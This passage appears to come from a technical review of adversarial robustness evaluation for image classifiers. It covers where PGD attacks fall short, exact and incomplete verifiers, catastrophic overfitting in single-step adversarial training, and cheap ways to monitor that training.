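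| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0 | 55.8 | 48.6 |
| PGD examples made on the ordinary network | 5.8 | 8.3 | 30.9 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 15.4 | 16.7 | 36.3 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 | 32.4 |

PGD made the network trained with reinforcement learning alone look more robust than it was. PGD run directly on this network found mistakes on only 44% of the images, while perturbations made on the ordinary network fooled it on 92%. An attack with full access to a network should do better than one that uses perturbations made on another, so PGD's search failed here. The network's advantage also almost vanished under APGD and under Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses no gradients.

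PGD ranked the networks in the wrong order. The network trained with plain reinforcement learning scored seven points higher than the version with adversarial training under PGD, but about 20 points lower under APGD and Square Attack.

The paper attributes PGD's failure to small gradients and unstable directions. During the attack, gradients had a length of about 0.1, compared with 0.6 on the ordinary network. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about −0.2 instead of 0.8, so consecutive steps tended to partly oppose each other. But the ℓ2 version of PGD in these experiments divides each gradient by its length, so small gradients can't have shortened the steps, and unstable directions are the likelier cause.

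Measuring gradients only at the clean images would have done little to reveal the problem, because their average length there was 1.95 for reinforcement learning and 2.16 for ordinary training. Recording the cosine between successive gradients during the attack takes almost no extra computation and would have revealed it.

ReLU networks pose another problem that running PGD for longer can't solve. As on the three-neuron network, PGD doesn't account for what would happen if an inactive neuron switched on. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) addresses this by giving the attack a separate variable for each neuron's on-off state. These variables vary continuously, so the attack can estimate whether switching a neuron would help. A penalty then pulls the input towards the region where the neurons actually have the chosen states.

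Yu and Gao's method and PGD performed similarly on an ordinary MNIST network with perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel. Adversarial training cut PGD's success rate from 96.78% to 4.92%, but the new method still succeeded on 27.93% of the inputs. PGD therefore understated the network's vulnerability by a factor of more than five, even though it ran long enough to converge. The comparison doesn't show that gradient methods in general would miss these inputs, since the only other baseline was the one-step FGSM. Each iteration of the new method took about 17 times as long as a PGD step, so restarting PGD for the same total time might also close some of the gap.

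### Comparing PGD with an exact solver

A better optimiser only raises the lower bound on the robust error. An exact solver can also prove that no allowed perturbation changes the network's prediction. This verification problem is coNP-hard in the worst case, but many trained networks are easier to verify.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each ReLU neuron by linear inequalities and one variable that must be 0 or 1. Suppose the neuron's input u stays between a negative bound l and a positive bound h within the ball. Its output s then satisfies

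s ≥ 0, s ≥ u, s ≤ ha, s ≤ u − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces s = 0, and setting a = 1 forces s = u. If the bounds on u show that it can't change sign in the ball, the neuron is linear there and doesn't need the variable a. The solver searches over the remaining variables until it finds a misclassified point or proves that the ball contains none.

The next table shows some of their results for MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks. The solver stopped after 20 minutes on each image, so the true robust error lies between the last two percentages. All errors include images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

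| Network | Budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | Error the solver found | Highest possible error | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 500 neurons | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312 s |
| Two hidden layers, 200 neurons each | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 7.3 s |
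| Small convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
| Small convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |

Each convolutional row is a separate network trained for its own budget. Reporting PGD's misses as a share of all images understates them, because the total includes images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Among the images that the network classifies correctly and an attack can flip, PGD missed 11% at a budget of 0.1 and 43% at 0.4.

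For the network with one hidden layer, PGD missed between 28% and 72% of these images. The range is wide because the solver often ran out of time. Shallow networks can be hard to verify. On average, 298 of this network's 500 neurons could change sign within the ball, compared with 55 of 400 in the network with two hidden layers.

Only the network with two hidden layers was trained on inputs perturbed by PGD, and PGD still missed 12% of the flips on it. The other networks were trained by minimising a provable upper bound on the loss, so their results are less relevant to adversarial training.

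Tjeng and colleagues then examined which flips PGD misses when run from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when a misclassified point lay close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply when the nearest one lay almost at the edge of the ball. They point out that one could build a network that appears robust to PGD by placing many of its misclassified points just inside the edge.

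Deleting small weights can make verification feasible. Setting the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights to zero raised the shallow network's clean error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The upper bound on its robust error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, and the solver timed out on 3% of the images instead of 16%. The proof applies to the pruned network, so that is the network to deploy.

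For larger networks or ℓ2 attacks, an incomplete verifier may be more practical. It proves some inputs safe but leaves others undecided, so its verified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is an upper bound. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) presents such a verifier and tests it against ℓ2 attacks on 200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two bounds were close in most cases, so PGD had found nearly all the flips on those networks. Several other verifiers left large gaps on the same networks, so a gap may be due to a weak verifier rather than a weak attack.

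*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports results for three verifiers on one MNIST network at a budget of 0.15. One certified none of the images, and the other two certified 84%. The slowest of the three took an average of 318 minutes per image. A cascade of verifiers cut this to 170 minutes and certified the same 84%.

A certificate may also not hold for the software that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MNIST networks built to behave differently depending on numerical precision. One had a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. State-of-the-art verifiers didn't cover all the ways such networks can run after deployment. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, but they show that a proof about exact arithmetic needs a separate argument about rounding.

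### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with k-step PGD needs k extra gradient computations for every update, so many researchers use a single FGSM step instead. This often works for a while, but then accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses while the network continues to resist the one-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. It can destroy robustness within one epoch, a single pass through the training data, so tests after training come too late.

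*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The training was repeated with the weights saved every 100 batches. During the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose and the training loss showed no sign of trouble.

A network with two hidden neurons and one input shows how this is possible. Let

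f(t) = 4 − 3σ(t + 1) + 7σ(t − 0.5)

with ReLU neurons, input t = 0, label +1 and budget 1. The margin at the input is 1 and falls as t grows, so FGSM takes a full step to t = 1. There the margin is 1.5, higher than before the attack. Halfway along the step, at t = 0.5, the margin is −0.5 and the label flips. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches that point on its second step. If training uses only the point at t = 1, it sees a network that has become more robust.

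A network with catastrophic overfitting can therefore satisfy a guarantee like Mianjy and Arora's Lemma 3.7 perfectly.

The attack in the example lowered the loss it was supposed to raise, which also suggests an easily computed warning sign. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls points where this happens abnormal adversarial examples. A few of them appear before the collapse, and penalising them during training can prevent it. Counting them requires only the loss before and after the attack.

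*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) describes another warning sign. Its attack averages the corners of the ℓ∞ ball to which successive gradients point. The paper measures the ratio of the resulting perturbation's ℓ2 length to the maximum, ν√d for d pixels. If two equally weighted gradients disagree in sign on a fraction q of the pixels, those pixels cancel and the ratio is √(1 − q). The ratio is 1 if all signs agree and 0.71 if half of them differ. In the one-input example, the gradients at t = 0 and t = 1 have opposite signs, so the ratio is 0.

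In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ratio stayed high while FGSM training was working and fell when accuracy under PGD fell. Two attack steps were enough to show the drop, although the two-step attack fooled the network on only 16% of the images. The test detects that the loss has become irregular, so it doesn't need to find the network's mistakes.

One training method uses this measurement to set the number of attack steps. At the start of each epoch, it computes the average ratio on a few batches. If the ratio is below a threshold, the method adds two steps to the attack for the rest of the epoch, and if it is above, the method halves the number of steps. Training took about as long as with one-step methods and avoided the collapse, but the networks were somewhat less robust than those trained with multi-step PGD.

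A simpler remedy is to add random noise before the single step. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that random starts can prevent the collapse. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that the collapse can still happen with random starts. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits a later method, N-FGSM, with preventing it by using stronger noise and not clipping the perturbation.

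It is less clear why multi-step attacks avoid the problem. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation from a one-step attack to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to recognise. Networks trained with FGSM gave much more uniform predictions on perturbed images of the same class than those trained with PGD. The paper's explanation is that a single step explores too few directions. That fits the data, but the uniform predictions could also result from the collapse.

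### Whether a weak attack can train a robust network

Mianjy and Arora concluded from their experiment with two digits that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. Several later results on harder data support this conclusion, with limits.

Weak attacks can be useful early in training. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the final network was more robust. They then developed a schedule that stops each attack once c falls below a threshold, and lowered the threshold to zero as training progressed, so attacks in the late epochs still had to converge well. On a large residual network, this schedule gave 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Under an attack that optimises a margin-based loss, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%, so much of the improvement may be specific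 to PGD.

The starting weights matter too. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM training from scratch on the Caltech256 image dataset produced almost no robustness to PGD at a budget of 8/255. Fine-tuning only the biases of a pretrained transformer was stable at budgets below 24/255, and fine-tuning with small added modules called adapters was stable below 16/255. Training so few parameters may leave the network too little freedom to develop the irregularities that make a single-step attack fail.

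*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tests training that attacks only some of the images in each batch. On MNIST, attacking a selected 20% to 30% of each batch gave 93.5% to 93.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD, close to the 93.9% from attacking every image. Choosing the images at random gave about 91.7%. This shows that training can work with fewer attacks, but it doesn't support using weaker ones, because the comparison doesn't test a weaker search on each image.

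By contrast, two-step training achieved 20.1% on CIFAR-10, and training collapsed under FGSM. These conflicting results make sense if a weak attack is adequate only while the loss is nearly linear within the ball. When it is, one gradient step comes close to the best attack, and extra steps add little. But training on that one step doesn't keep the loss nearly linear, and the training loss can't be used to detect when it no longer is.

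Training with a weak attack therefore requires monitoring with a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, an epoch of FGSM training takes about 100,000 gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the update on each of 50,000 images. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch adds 10,000, or 10%. The two-step distortion test on the same images adds 2%. If either test shows a collapse, the weights saved after the previous epoch may still be robust.
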